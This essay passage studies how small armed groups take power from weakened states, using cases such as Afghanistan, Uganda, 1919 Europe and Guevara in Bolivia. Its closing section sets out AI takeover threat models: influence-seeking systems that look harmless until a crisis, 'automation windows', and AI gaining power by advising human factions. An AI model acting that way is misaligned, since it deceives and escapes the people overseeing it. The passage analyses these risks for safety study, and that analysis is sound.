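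This looked a lot like the early stages in Afghanistan. In *JNIM and FLA Coordinate Attacks Across Mali*, BISI saw a "realistic possibility" that insurgents would overthrow the government within a year. Nasr (2026), in *What Were the Reasons and the Consequences of the 25 April Attacks?*, thought the political momentum for regime change was still missing. Russia gave up several northern towns, but Nasr expects it to keep protecting the junta, because friendly governments in the region matter more to it than defeating jihadists. JNIM is also fighting a local branch of Islamic State, and could lose fighters to that rival if it broke with al-Qaeda as HTS did. Nasrullah (2026), in *Victory for al-Qaeda's Affiliate in Mali Would be a Catastrophe*, also rejects the comparison with Syria.

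The war has gone back and forth since. In September JNIM attacked a post on the edge of Bamako, the capital, and a drone base at Sévaré. AllAfrica's *Les jihadistes remettent la pression aux Fama et leurs alliés* (2026) described the attacks as a sign that the advantage was shifting. By October the army was on the offensive in the north, suffering heavy casualties and making formal agreements with friendly militias, according to Africa Intelligence's *With its northern offensive underway, Bamako seeks to bring armed groups onside* (2026). AllAfrica's *Série d'attaques jihadistes contre l'armée et au domicile de Youssouf Toloba* (2026) reports that JNIM claimed three more attacks on army positions on 30 November. The government has lasted more than seven months since the April offensive, and BISI's forecast period has several months left.

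Madagascar's government, by contrast, fell in under three weeks in 2025. Young people began protesting about water and power cuts on 25 September. An elite army unit joined them on 11 October, and its colonel took power three days later. The same unit had helped to install the ousted president in 2009. No outside vanguard was ready to compete with the soldiers for power.

### What Washington expected in Kabul

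American officials had known for years that the Afghan army was weak, but they misjudged how long a collapse would take. In 2014 the commander of international forces, General Joseph Dunford, told the Senate that the Afghan forces would deteriorate once foreign troops left and that the only debate was how fast. In February 2021 General Kenneth McKenzie warned Pakistani officials that an early withdrawal could bring down the government.

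| Date | Forecast | Time until Kabul fell |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Schroden: after a US withdrawal, a slight Taliban advantage that would grow | Seven months |
| June 2021 | US intelligence, as reported in the press: collapse possible six months after the withdrawal | Less than two months |
| 1 August 2021 | Ghani: a plan to turn the war around within six months | Two weeks |
| 11 August 2021 | US intelligence, as reported in the press: Kabul could fall within 90 days | Four days |

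The collapse came within the August estimate's 90 days, but it came after only four, so the estimate was little use to anyone planning an evacuation. Mark Milley, the top US military officer, said later that neither he nor anyone else had seen signs of a collapse in 11 days. Schroden wrote on 12 August that he had been wrong to expect the army to stand and defend the cities.

People still disagree about whether this was a failure of foresight. The U.S. Army War College's *Deconstructing the Collapse of Afghanistan National Security and Defense Forces* (2022) calls the collapse "widely anticipated". *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* holds that nobody foresaw its speed, although SIGAR's earlier reports had pointed to the underlying problems. These positions are compatible, because experts expected the army to lose but misjudged when. SIGAR attributes part of the error to American assessments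 that counted equipment and training but left out morale.

Ghani was even more mistaken. He thought Afghanistan mattered too much for the Americans to leave. His intelligence service told him about the withdrawal five days before Biden announced it, but Ghani's vice-president dismissed the news as an American plot, and Ghani ignored the briefing. His former finance minister said people kept problems from him because they didn't want to anger him.

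Foreign governments also overestimated Assad's hold on power. The Arab League readmitted Syria in 2023, and in July 2024 Italy decided to send an ambassador back to Damascus. Governments would have had little reason to restore ties if they had expected him to fall soon.

### Why discontent stays hidden

The economist Timur Kuran offered a general explanation in *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the revolutions in Eastern Europe two years earlier. People who dislike a government often pretend to support it, because honesty is dangerous. Kuran calls this preference falsification. Each person will drop the pretence after seeing a large enough share of others do so, and that share is the person's threshold. The thresholds are invisible, and people may not even know their own.

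An example in Kuran's style has ten people with these thresholds, in percent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

Of ten people, the first protests regardless of what the others do, so 10 percent are in open opposition. Everyone else will join only if at least 20 percent are already protesting, so no one follows. Now suppose a bad week lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10 percent. The second person joins, which makes 20 percent and brings in the third. That makes 30 percent and brings in the fourth, and so on until 90 percent are protesting and only the last person holds out.

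In a second country, where the only difference is that the third person needs 30 percent rather than 20, the second person's bad week raises the opposition only from 10 percent to 20. Before that week the two countries looked identical, since each had one protester and nine apparently loyal citizens. An observer would have needed to know the third person's private threshold to tell them apart.

Kuran cites a survey, taken after the Berlin Wall opened, in which East Germans were asked whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. Five percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise, even though East Germans had made the revolution themselves. After a revolution, people have a reason to talk about old grievances, so a revolution that few people expected soon comes to look inevitable.

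Kuran's theory is easy to misuse, because if thresholds are always hidden, any surprise confirms it and no evidence can count against it. It also fits Syria better than Afghanistan. Assad's soldiers kept quiet until they walked away, as Kuran would expect, but Afghan soldiers did not hide much. *The New York Times* reported in April 2021 that some in Helmand were already trying to negotiate their way out of a base. Analysts still misjudged the date of the collapse despite these public warning signs, because each unit's decision depended so strongly on the others' that a small error about any one of them could make the forecast badly wrong.

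Lenin made the same kind of mistake about a state he was trying to overthrow. In January 1917 he told young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the revolution, though in the same lecture he called Europe "pregnant with revolution". The tsar fell about seven weeks later. Lenin was speaking of a revolution across Europe, so the February rising did not strictly prove him wrong. But he had studied the Russian state for more than twenty years, and nothing he said suggests that he expected it to fall that winter.

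### How well statistical forecasts do

Governments also pay for statistical forecasts. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) presents one built with CIA funding. An irregular leadership change breaks a country's own laws or conventions, whether through a coup, a revolt, mass protests or an assassination. The paper counts 45 of these between March 2001 and March 2014, in monthly data on up to 168 countries. About 35 percent were military coups and 38 percent followed mass protests, so armed rebellions account for at most about a quarter.

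The model uses slow-moving conditions, such as a country's wealth and type of government, to estimate whether the country is at risk, and separately uses faster signals, such as protests, to estimate when a change might come. The forecast combines seven models, each built around a theme such as public discontent or internal conflict.

Such events are so rare that ordinary accuracy is almost useless for judging a forecast. With 45 changes in about 26,000 country-months, a forecaster who always answered "no change" would be right 99.8 percent of the time but miss every collapse. A fairer test is to look at what happened in the countries the model ranked highest.

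For April to September 2014, the five countries rated most at risk of an irregular change of leader were Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand. Thailand's army seized power on 22 May. In Yemen, the Houthi rebels took the capital in September, but the president did not resign until January 2015. The other three countries had no irregular change in those six months. Burkina Faso was not among the five, and its president fell a month after the period ended.

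One clear hit in five is about twenty times the rate that random picks would achieve, because the average country had about a 1 percent chance of an irregular change in any six months. But this was a single forecast, and the team delivered it two weeks before the Thai coup, during an obvious political crisis.

A better-known model, presented by Jack Goldstone and colleagues in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), did well over a longer period. It distinguished countries that would become unstable from those that would not, two years ahead and with more than 80 percent accuracy. Its definition of instability was broader and included civil wars. When Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues retested the model in *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), they found that it had performed best in 1995–2004, the decade its creators used to validate it, and relatively poorly afterwards.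 The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline, and the causes of instability seem to change over time.

Even a model with 80 percent accuracy would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that two of 168 countries will have an irregular change in the next six months, and that a model correctly classifies 80 percent of such countries and 80 percent of the rest. It will probably catch one or two of the real cases and wrongly flag about 33 of the other 166 countries, so only about one warning in 22 will be right. A foreign ministry can still use these warnings, because watching a country closely takes few resources.

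### Striking too early

A rebel group cannot treat a false alarm so lightly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government is weak enough to fall in 5 months out of every 100, and that the rebels judge its condition correctly 80 percent of the time. They will recognise 4 of the 5 months in which it could fall, but they will also see an opportunity in 19 of the 95 in which it could not. An attack will therefore look promising in 23 months, and the rebels will be wrong about 19 of them.

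Real leaders probably do worse. They hear mainly from their own supporters, and they have staked their lives on the belief that the government is rotten. When several factions decide separately when to act, the most optimistic one tends to move first and draw the others in, as happened to the Bolsheviks in the July Days. Waiting is also risky, because members drift away and a rival may act first, so an organisation that fears missing its only chance has a reason to attack on weak evidence.

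The Taliban also misjudged their timing more than once. They captured the city of Kunduz in 2015 and held it for 15 days before Afghan and American forces drove them out, and their attack on Ghazni failed in 2018. They could survive these defeats because they had refuge in Pakistan and income from the countryside. The opportunity they eventually took was easy to recognize because Washington had announced the date of its departure.

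HTS does not seem to have foreseen Assad's fall either. By most accounts it planned a limited offensive around Aleppo and went further when the army gave way. It learned how weak the state was by attacking it, and it had a province to retreat to if the attack failed. Most armed vanguards have no such refuge, and some, like the men who landed in Cuba from the *Corinthia* in 1957, never get a second attempt.

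## How often small armed groups fail when the state is weak

Rebels who lose their first fight seldom leave much of a record, and historians rarely write about them. A few people plan a rising in a remote district, someone tells the police, and within weeks the leaders are dead, in prison or abroad. Anyone who relies on history books will therefore greatly overestimate how often rebels win. Uganda is one of the few countries where a researcher has tried to identify the groups that failed as well as those that succeeded.

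### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

In *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), the political scientist Janet Lewis tried to identify every rebel group that formed in Uganda after Yoweri Museveni's guerrillas captured the capital, Kampala, in January 1986. She counted a group if it had a command structure and had attacked the Ugandan state or made definite plans to do so. Sixteen groups met this test over the next two decades. All wanted to take over the central government, and none succeeded.

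Only four of the 16 groups became what Lewis calls viable, a low bar that required keeping a base in Uganda with at least 100 troops for at least three months. One of the four, the Uganda People's Army (UPA), had well over 1,000 fighters at its peak but never came within hundreds of kilometres of Kampala. The best known, the Lord's Resistance Army, fought in Uganda until 2005 and abducted roughly 25,000 children, but never came close to taking power. The other twelve groups held a base in Uganda for no more than a month or two before the army destroyed them or drove them across a border.

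*Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* (Larson and Lewis, 2014) describes how Lewis searched for these groups. She started with documents from Uganda's Amnesty Commission, then spent about 14 months between 2009 and 2011 interviewing former rebels, intelligence officers, officials and villagers. Former rebels could talk openly because an amnesty protects those who have renounced violence. The count of sixteen groups is probably still a minimum, since a group that fell apart before its first attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

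The standard datasets contain few of these groups. The Correlates of War dataset includes one of the sixteen, the Lord's Resistance Army, and dates its war from 1993, five years after the group formed. A more detailed dataset from research institutes in Uppsala and Oslo includes seven, and covers conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year. Lewis found that 147 of 189 statistical articles on civil war in ten leading journals relied on these two datasets or two similar ones. Stephan and Chenoweth's success rate of 26 percent rests largely on lists of major wars, so it probably leaves out most groups of this kind too.

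The Ugandan state in 1986 was weak but had not collapsed. Income per person had fallen by about two-fifths since 1971, and the government had little presence outside the towns. But Museveni had just won a war, and his soldiers obeyed him. The sixteen groups therefore show how rebels fare against a poor state whose army still fights, which is much more common than a mutiny in the capital.

### Why informers were so dangerous

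A new rebel group has few people and few guns, so even a weak army can destroy it once the army knows where it is. Villagers usually learn of the rebels before the army does. A handful of rebels cannot watch everyone in the area, so they have little hope of discovering who informed on them. Threats therefore do little to protect them, and they need nearly everyone to keep quiet voluntarily.

A rebel camp is hard to keep secret when many people know about it. Suppose 200 villagers know and each has a 1 percent chance of telling the army. The chance that nobody tells is then 13 percent (0.99^200). If each villager's chance of telling falls to 0.1 percent, the chance that the camp stays secret rises to 82 percent. A small change in how villagers feel about the rebels can therefore decide whether the group survives.

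Real villagers also influence one another. In Larson and Lewis's model, people keep the secret if they hear from someone they trust that the rebels are strong and if they expect their neighbours to keep it too. Such news travels mainly between relatives. In much of rural Africa, people marry outside their clan but inside their ethnic group, so family ties extend further where one group predominates than where several live side by side. According to *Kinship and insurgency* (Merriman 2020), a report of a talk by Lewis, news travelled eight times as widely in one ethnically uniform Ugandan village as in a mixed one.

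The sixteen groups fit this theory. They formed all over Uganda, some of them close to Kampala, and Larson and Lewis found no clear link between where they started and poverty, mountains or nearby borders. But only groups that formed in ethnically uniform areas became viable. The average chance that two random residents belonged to different ethnic groups was 20 percent in the areas where the four viable groups formed, compared with 47 percent for the groups that failed. With only four successes, one or two unusual cases could produce much of that gap.

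Larson and Lewis also compared two groups that took up arms in eastern Uganda in 1987. The UPA formed in Teso, where the great majority of people were ethnic Iteso. Of the 34 villagers interviewed near its first base, 28 had first heard about the group from someone else in their village. When soldiers asked where the rebels were, people answered "I don't know" so regularly that a local newspaper called it a chorus. The army did not find the base for months.

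Fight Obote Back Again (FOBA) formed in Bukedi, a district to the south on an old migration route, where people spoke about ten dialects from three language groups. Only 16 of 31 villagers there had first heard about the rebels from other people. FOBA's members had to walk from village to village to explain themselves, and one local leader recalled that the group "looked like a joke". Villagers told the government when and where FOBA planned to meet. The group had perhaps 300 to 500 fighters at its peak, but could never keep a base in Uganda and operated from one about five kilometres inside Kenya. The army captured FOBA's leader in September 1988.

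Merriman objects that Lewis pays too little attention to what the groups wanted. FOBA hoped to restore Milton Obote, a deposed president, which may have put villagers off. The objection is reasonable, although the UPA's two founders had also served Obote's government, as military and police commanders. The study is weaker in its interviews, which took place more than twenty years later, when everyone knew which group had lasted. That knowledge may have coloured what people remembered.

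The UPA survived through secrecy but did not win. More than half of the villagers near its first bases said most people they knew had at first expected it to capture Kampala. By mid-1991 the army was winning. Rebels who surrendered, often in return for promised jobs in the army or government, told the army what they knew about other rebels. The UPA made peace in 1992.

### Museveni's own war

Lewis asked former rebel leaders why they had expected to win. Most of them mentioned Museveni, the president they were fighting, and their reasoning was essentially "If Museveni could do it, why couldn't I?" They were selecting on the outcome by judging their chances from the one recent rebellion that had succeeded.

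Museveni's group, later called the National Resistance Army (NRA), made its first attack in February 1981. *Guerrillas Don't Die Easily* (Schubert 2006) puts its strength at 27 men, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) puts it at 35. The group was more experienced than its size suggests. Museveni had been fighting Ugandan governments for a decade. In 1972 he joined an attack by exiles on the barracks at Mbarara, where the army killed many of them. According to Brittain's *The Liberation of Kampala*, that defeat persuaded him to turn to guerrilla war. In 1979 he led one of the groups that helped the Tanzanian army remove the dictator Idi Amin. Many of his former fighters then joined Uganda's new army, and some deserted to rejoin him in 1981.

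Museveni was fighting Obote, who had returned to power in December 1980 through an election that Schubert calls fraudulent. Museveni came from the south-west but based the rebellion north of Kampala among the Baganda, the country's largest ethnic group. They had hated Obote since the 1960s, when he abolished their kingdom. Museveni also allied with Yusufu Lule, a former president who was also a Muganda. By the end of 1981 the NRA had about 900 fighters.

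The NRA then came close to defeat. Late in 1982 the army began killing and expelling people in the area, and the guerrillas retreated north with very little food. The army's violence also brought them recruits. Schubert interviewed more than twenty former guerrillas, and several of the lower-ranking ones had joined after soldiers attacked their villages or killed their relatives. Mugisha Muntu, later the NRA's commander, said that its "main recruiting officer" was Obote. The official history of the war treats the hunger and the retreat as part of a long-term plan, but ordinary fighters remembered being afraid and having doubts.

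In July 1985 Obote's own generals overthrew him. Six months later the NRA took Kampala, with 8,000 to 10,000 fighters by Schubert's estimate or about 20,000 by UCDP's. The elite had split before the final advance, as it had in Russia, although four years of guerrilla war had probably helped cause the split.

Schubert describes the NRA as the first rebel movement in postcolonial Africa to win from the middle of a country without substantial outside support. But in Museveni's own account, in KKCR's *The Galamba─Bireembo Trek*, more than half of the rifles he lists came from abroad. He says the NRA captured 4,000 from the army and received 5,000 from Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's leader, and 800 from Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. The account seems to place Nyerere's delivery in about September 1985, after the generals' coup, so those rifles may have hastened the NRA's victory more than they made it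 possible.

Other groups fought the same government and lost. Chekwech's *The armed groups of 1980s* summarises the historian A. B. K. Kasozi's account of them. The Uganda Freedom Movement attacked Kampala three days after Museveni's first attack, and Obote's soldiers fled the city for more than 12 hours, but the movement failed to take power. It tried again in April, lost its weapons in an attack on a barracks in February 1982 and broke up that September. Some of its survivors formed a new group, which also failed. The Uganda National Rescue Front, mostly Amin's former soldiers, held the north-western region of West Nile until the army drove it to the Sudanese border in December 1982. Of these four groups, only Museveni's won, and the true share that succeeded is lower because UCDP mentions numerous other armed groups in the same years.

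Museveni made sure nobody else could seize power as he had. His government placed a security representative in every village. According to Merriman, no rebel groups were operating in Uganda by 2020, and Lewis thinks the network of village informers is the main reason.

### Berlin, Munich and Budapest, 1919

Uganda's later rebels faced an army that obeyed orders. Conditions were at first more favorable for the radicals who tried to take power in central Europe after the First World War. By November 1918 Germany had lost the war and was short of food. Sailors had mutinied at Kiel, and councils of sailors, soldiers and workers were taking over the northern ports, as History Today's *The Spartacist Uprising in Berlin* recounts. The emperor abdicated.

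In Munich, the capital of Bavaria, a small group of socialists led by Kurt Eisner overthrew the king on 7 November. They met no serious resistance and shed no blood, according to Grau's *Revolution, 1918/1919*. But Eisner's party won only 2.5 percent of the vote in the elections that followed, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The bloody end of the Munich Soviet*. An assassin killed him on his way to parliament to resign.

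The rising in Berlin began on 5 January 1919. Its best-known leaders, Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, belonged to the Spartacists, who had just founded Germany's Communist Party. A radical police chief whom the government had dismissed handed out weapons, armed protesters occupied a newspaper's offices, and thousands of people came into the city centre. But some members of the committee in charge wanted to keep fighting, while others opened talks with Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who led the government. The rebels also tried to win over the army regiments in the city and failed, according to History Today. In Petrograd, by contrast, the garrison had agreed to follow the Soviet's committee before the Bolsheviks occupied any buildings.

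Ebert used the army and the Freikorps, volunteer militias mostly of former soldiers, to crush the rising. They killed Luxemburg and Liebknecht, and the election for a national assembly took place on 19 January as planned. History Skills' *Why the Spartacist uprising failed in Germany* quotes the historian Heinrich August Winkler calling the rising an "attempted coup by a radical minority". That phrase would also fit Pipes's view of Petrograd, so it cannot explain why the Spartacists failed when the attempt in Petrograd succeeded.

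Munich's radicals tried again that spring. They declared a council republic on 7 April, and communists took it over on 13 April after supporters of the elected premier tried to suppress it by force, according to *Aufmarsch berittener Soldaten nach dem Sieg über die Münchner Räterepublik* (German History in Documents and Images). The communists raised a Red Army, which won its first fights near Dachau while food ran short in the city. Government troops and Freikorps captured Munich in early May, and the Bayerische Akademie der Wissenschaften reports that hundreds of people died.

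The rebels' bloodless success in Bavaria came only six months before their bloody defeat. Their aims explain part of the difference, because many Bavarians wanted peace in November 1918 and far fewer wanted communism in April 1919. But the government had changed more. Almost nobody would fight for the king in November, but by the spring Ebert had found men who would fight for the republic, even though much of the old army had dissolved. A collapsed state can sometimes replace its soldiers within weeks, so a small armed group may lose its chance before it is ready to act.

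Hungary's communists took power without fighting in March 1919. The government resigned rather than accept an Allied demand to give up more territory, and the Social Democrats formed a new government with the communists, whose leader, Béla Kun, was in prison at the time. Kun's army advanced into Slovakia that spring, but an attack on the Romanians failed in July. His government fell around the end of that month, and Romanian troops entered Budapest a few days later. The collapse that allowed the communists to take power had also left them without an army strong enough to defend the country.

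Between late 1917 and the spring of 1919, radicals took control of Petrograd, Helsinki, Budapest and Munich, and tried to take Berlin. By the end of 1919 only the Bolsheviks were still in power. This list leaves out smaller, less famous attempts, so the true success rate was probably lower than one in five.

### The Cuban model abroad

Guevara went to Bolivia in November 1966 to test his theory that a small band could create the conditions for revolution. He had at most about fifty fighters, including more than a dozen Cuban veterans. He started in a stronger position than Castro, whose force had shrunk to about twenty men within weeks of landing in Cuba. Bolivia was one of the poorest countries in the region, and its president, René Barrientos, had first taken power in a coup in 1964.

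Bolivia's Communist Party refused to support Guevara's campaign unless the party controlled it. In March 1967 two deserters told the authorities about the camp, and fighting began before the band was ready. The band won its first ambushes, then split into two columns that never found each other. Hardly any local peasants joined. Many Bolivian peasants had received land after the revolution of 1952, and Guevara complained in his diary that the people around him were turning into informers. In August a farmer helped the army ambush one column at a river crossing. On 8 October, after another local man reported Guevara's group, soldiers trained by American special forces captured him. They executed him the next day.

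Guevara's band in Bolivia failed for much the same reason as FOBA, even though he was the most famous guerrilla in the world and the band had experienced fighters and Cuban money. Bolivia's army was unimpressive, but its soldiers kept obeying orders, and villagers told them where to look for the guerrillas.

The sociologist Timothy Wickham-Crowley made the fullest comparison of such movements in *Guerrillas and Revolution in Latin America* (1992). Guerrillas fought in many Latin American countries after 1956, but they took power only in Cuba in 1959 and Nicaragua in 1979. Wickham-Crowley found five conditions that occurred together only in those two cases:

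- a guerrilla movement existed;
- it had the support of many peasants;
- it was militarily strong enough to survive and grow;
- it faced a personal dictatorship that had alienated much of society;
- the dictator lost the support of the United States.

El Salvador's guerrillas in the 1980s met the first three conditions and still did not win. The government they fought rested on the army as an institution, and the United States kept paying for the war against them. This supports Goodwin's argument about patrimonial governments and suggests that the guerrillas' own efforts mattered, but only to a limited extent. But with only two winners, the comparison cannot show that all five conditions are necessary, because a third group that won without one of them would have ruled that condition out.

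The comparison also leaves out most of the failures. Wickham-Crowley studied only the major movements, because the others had left too few traces. In a passage that Larson and Lewis quote, he says that guerrilla movements appeared throughout Latin America in the 1960s, "but most died an early death".

### What the missing failures do to the numbers

Studying only the successes can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 small armed groups try to take power. Fifty of them face collapsing states and win 20 percent of the time, which gives 10 expected victories. The other 950 face functioning states and win 1 percent of the time, which gives 9.5. About half of the 19.5 expected victories therefore happen in collapsing states, even though 80 percent of the groups there fail.

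A historian who studied only the winners would find that 51 percent had faced a collapsing state, although only one in twenty of all groups had. Collapse does matter, since it makes a group twenty times as likely to win. But most groups facing a collapsing state still fail, as 40 of the 50 do here. The historian couldn't work out their 20 percent success rate from a list of winners, because the list leaves out the groups that failed.

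The 20 percent is also a rate per group, and the rate per state may be very different. If each of the 50 groups fights in a different collapsing state, one state in five falls to an armed group. If there are only ten states, with five groups in each, the same ten victories could mean that all ten fall. Obote's Uganda was closer to the second case, because an armed group took the state but most of the groups that fought for it lost.

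Incomplete records make the problem worse. Suppose that a dataset includes every winner but misses losers as often as the standard datasets missed Lewis's sixteen groups:

| Losers that the dataset includes | Apparent success rate in collapsing states | Apparent success rate in functioning states | Apparent success rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| 7 in 16, as in the Uppsala–Oslo data | 36% | 2% | 4% |
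| 1 in 16, as in Correlates of War | 80% | 14% | 24% |

In the last row, a true success rate of 2 percent looks like 24 percent. That is close to Stephan and Chenoweth's 26 percent, but the match is a coincidence because the chances are invented. The example still shows that a published rate can be about a quarter even when the rate among all the groups that try is far lower. Leaving out the losers also makes collapse look much less important. It multiplies a group's chances by 20 in the first row but by only about 6 in the last.

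The real distortion may be smaller for collapsing states. Historians know a lot about the rising in Berlin because it happened in a capital in front of journalists, whereas FOBA met at night in villages that few outsiders visited. Nobody has yet done for collapsing states what Lewis did for Uganda, so the success rate of small armed groups in them is unknown.

### Keeping power

Rebels are often still weak when they take power. The political scientist George Pettee wrote that they enter power "like fearful children, exploring an empty house, not sure that it is empty". Levitsky and Way, who quote Pettee in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, count twenty authoritarian regimes since 1900 that came to power through violent revolution from below and then tried to transform society. They exclude Museveni's government, which they consider less radical.

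About 71 percent of revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of other authoritarian regimes. Levitsky and Way also looked for regimes that had ended too soon to appear in the usual data. They checked 219 leaders who had held power for between a day and a year, and found two more revolutionary governments, Finland's in 1918 and Hungary's in 1919.

Four of the twenty regimes fell early: those two, the Khmer Rouge (1975–1979) and the first Taliban government (1996–2001). Foreign armies played a large part in all four defeats. The Khmer Rouge provoked a war with Vietnam, and the Taliban refused to break with al-Qaeda after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Levitsky and Way note that all four countries were small and vulnerable to intervention, but consider four cases too few for a firm conclusion. On this view, Russia's size gave the Bolsheviks time that Kun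 did not have.

They argue that the surviving regimes lasted because their radical policies made enemies. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war, which either destroyed the new regime or forced it to unite, build a loyal army and eliminate its rivals. Only two of the twenty regimes, Bolivia's and Guinea-Bissau's, were overthrown by their own soldiers. But war may also have removed the weakest regimes, in which case some of the survivors were already strong before they fought.

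*Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (Clarke 2023) examines a narrower danger, attempts by members of the old regime to return to power within ten years. It covers 123 revolutions between 1900 and 2015, violent and nonviolent. Old regimes made 98 attempts, and 22 succeeded. Attempts were about as common after violent revolutions as after nonviolent ones, but about 10 percent succeeded after violent revolutions and nearly 50 percent after nonviolent ones, probably because the violent victors had soldiers of their own. The old regime came back after 5 of the 63 revolutions whose leaders had an armed force, and after 17 of the 60 whose leaders had none.

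In the summer of 1933 a bus drivers' strike in Cuba grew into a general strike, part of the army turned against President Gerardo Machado, and he fled. Students and rebellious sergeants then installed a government under Ramón Grau, a professor. Grau had no troops except the old army, which Fulgencio Batista now commanded. In November one of Grau's ministers, Antonio Guiteras, began to organise an armed force to counter Batista, but it was too late. Batista forced Grau out in January 1934, after about a hundred days in office.

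After taking power in 1959, Castro dismantled the old army instead of depending on it, put former guerrillas in charge of much of the state and replaced three-quarters of the cabinet within a year. His armed forces, which grew to about 300,000 by the early 1960s, caught a planeload of armed opponents sent from the Dominican Republic in 1959 and wore down a rebellion in the Escambray mountains over several years. In April 1961 they defeated about 1,400 American-backed exiles at the Bay of Pigs in less than three days.

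The two revolutions also differed in other ways. Grau's supporters were divided, and the United States tacitly backed Batista's coup. Castro later had Soviet help, though Clarke notes that most of it came after the Bay of Pigs. The larger dataset includes violent groups only if they had already beaten or outlasted an army, which may partly explain their staying power. The study also counts a revolution as a failure only if the old regime returns, so it excludes Vietnam's overthrow of the Khmer Rouge.

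A rough calculation suggests that armed groups' greater ability to keep power does not make up for how seldom they win it. Clarke estimates that the old regime returns after about 8 percent of the most violent revolutions and 20 percent of the least violent. If 26 percent of armed campaigns succeed and 92 percent of those victories last, 24 percent of armed campaigns win and avoid the old regime's return. For nonviolent campaigns, a success rate of 53 percent and a survival rate of 80 percent mean that 42 percent do so. However, the two studies count different events, and Crabtree and Holbein dispute the gap between the two success rates.

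## The argument that AI systems could exploit a weakened state

Many people who worry about AI takeover think AI systems could take power without beating a healthy government in open war. They expect such systems to act when governments are already in trouble, or to gain control so gradually that nobody fights them. They worry about misaligned systems, whose aims differ from those their developers intended. Such a system might seek power because, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others argue, power is useful for almost any aim.

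These systems could exploit a state's weakness during two kinds of window. A crisis window opens when a war, disaster or cyberattack that no AI system planned leaves a government unable to cope with anything else. An automation window opens when a government has handed so much of its work to AI systems that it could not defend itself if they stopped obeying. This can happen in peacetime, even in a state that looks stronger than ever.

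### A period of heightened vulnerability

In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how a crisis could turn a slow problem into a sudden one. Developers train AI systems by reinforcing whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because people will use it more widely if it performs well, so training may not remove it. While people can still correct mistakes, such a system does best by being useful and looking harmless. Some systems will fail visibly, but if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a bigger warning.

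Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. A system that seeks influence then has much less reason to behave well. Christiano thought the catastrophe would probably come "during some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock makes a few systems fail, which worsens the crisis. Other systems then face conditions unlike anything in their training, and frightened people make mistakes too.

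An example with invented numbers shows why the catastrophe is most likely during a crisis. Suppose a society's ability to recover from a mass failure of automation starts at 100 points and falls by 5 points a year, as people lose the skills and equipment to manage without it. The society needs at least 40 points to recover. In calm conditions, its score falls below 40 after 12 years. A war that temporarily removes another 20 points would push the score below 40 at any time after year 8. If such wars are common, the catastrophe will probably happen during one of them.

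But the same society would lose its ability to recover by year 13 even if it stayed at peace. In this version of the argument, people lose control because they grow dependent on automation, and avoiding wars would only delay that loss. By contrast, leaving the war would have removed much of the pressure on Russia's Provisional Government.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained in the comments on Christiano's post that readers would miss how the story ends, with AI systems in control of armies that humanity cannot beat. Christiano replied that AI systems would probably succeed before they could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to win than a clean war. Shulman agreed that humanity's divisions could let AI systems act earlier, but thought the systems would end up controlling the means of force either way. He also imagined a world in which AI systems had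 taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control.

The historical cases somewhat support the idea that division matters. Mobutu kept power in Zaire only as long as foreign governments would send troops to save him. A country losing control of its AI systems might also need help from abroad, and its rivals might prefer to see it weakened.

### The conquistadors

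In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputes a common view that an AI system starting in a laboratory with almost no money or equipment would need godlike intelligence or technology to overpower the rest of the world. He offers three European commanders as counterexamples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived with fewer than 200 men and brought down the Inca Empire in the 1530s. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about six years.

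All three had better weapons than most of their opponents, but the weapons were far from unbeatable. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and the soldiers mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Cortés's force was nearly destroyed several times.

Kokotajlo explains their success by treating conquest as a diplomatic process in which a commander persuades more and more people to obey. Each victory brings allies who help to win the next one, so the commander never has to fight every enemy at once. Kokotajlo estimates that 98 percent of Cortés's army were native allies, many of them from peoples who hated Aztec rule. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and found allies among the losing side. An AI system might similarly start by advising one human faction in a conflict and become more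 powerful than the people it advised. It would need to be better at strategy and persuasion than its rivals, but not invincible.

Critics object that the Spanish conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor within months of the Spaniards' expulsion from the capital. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler a few years before Pizarro's conquest, and the struggle to succeed him became the civil war. The best answer is Kokotajlo's Portuguese example, because Albuquerque had no such help.

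Another answer is that the conquerors were outnumbered so heavily that disease makes little difference. If they beat empires 10,000 times their size, and epidemics had already destroyed nine-tenths of those empires' strength, they still beat opponents 1,000 times their size. The critics respond that strength does not fall in proportion to population. A state that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, and with it nearly all its power. But most of the deaths in Mexico came in the decades after the conquest, so the Aztec state had lost far less than nine-tenths of its people when Cortés attacked.

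The objection that disease explains the conquistadors' victories also supports the argument about crisis windows. If they won only because epidemics and civil war had crippled their opponents, their victories are weaker evidence of what a modest advantage can achieve, but stronger evidence that a small force can exploit a crisis. Europeans had brought smallpox to the Americas without planning to use it.

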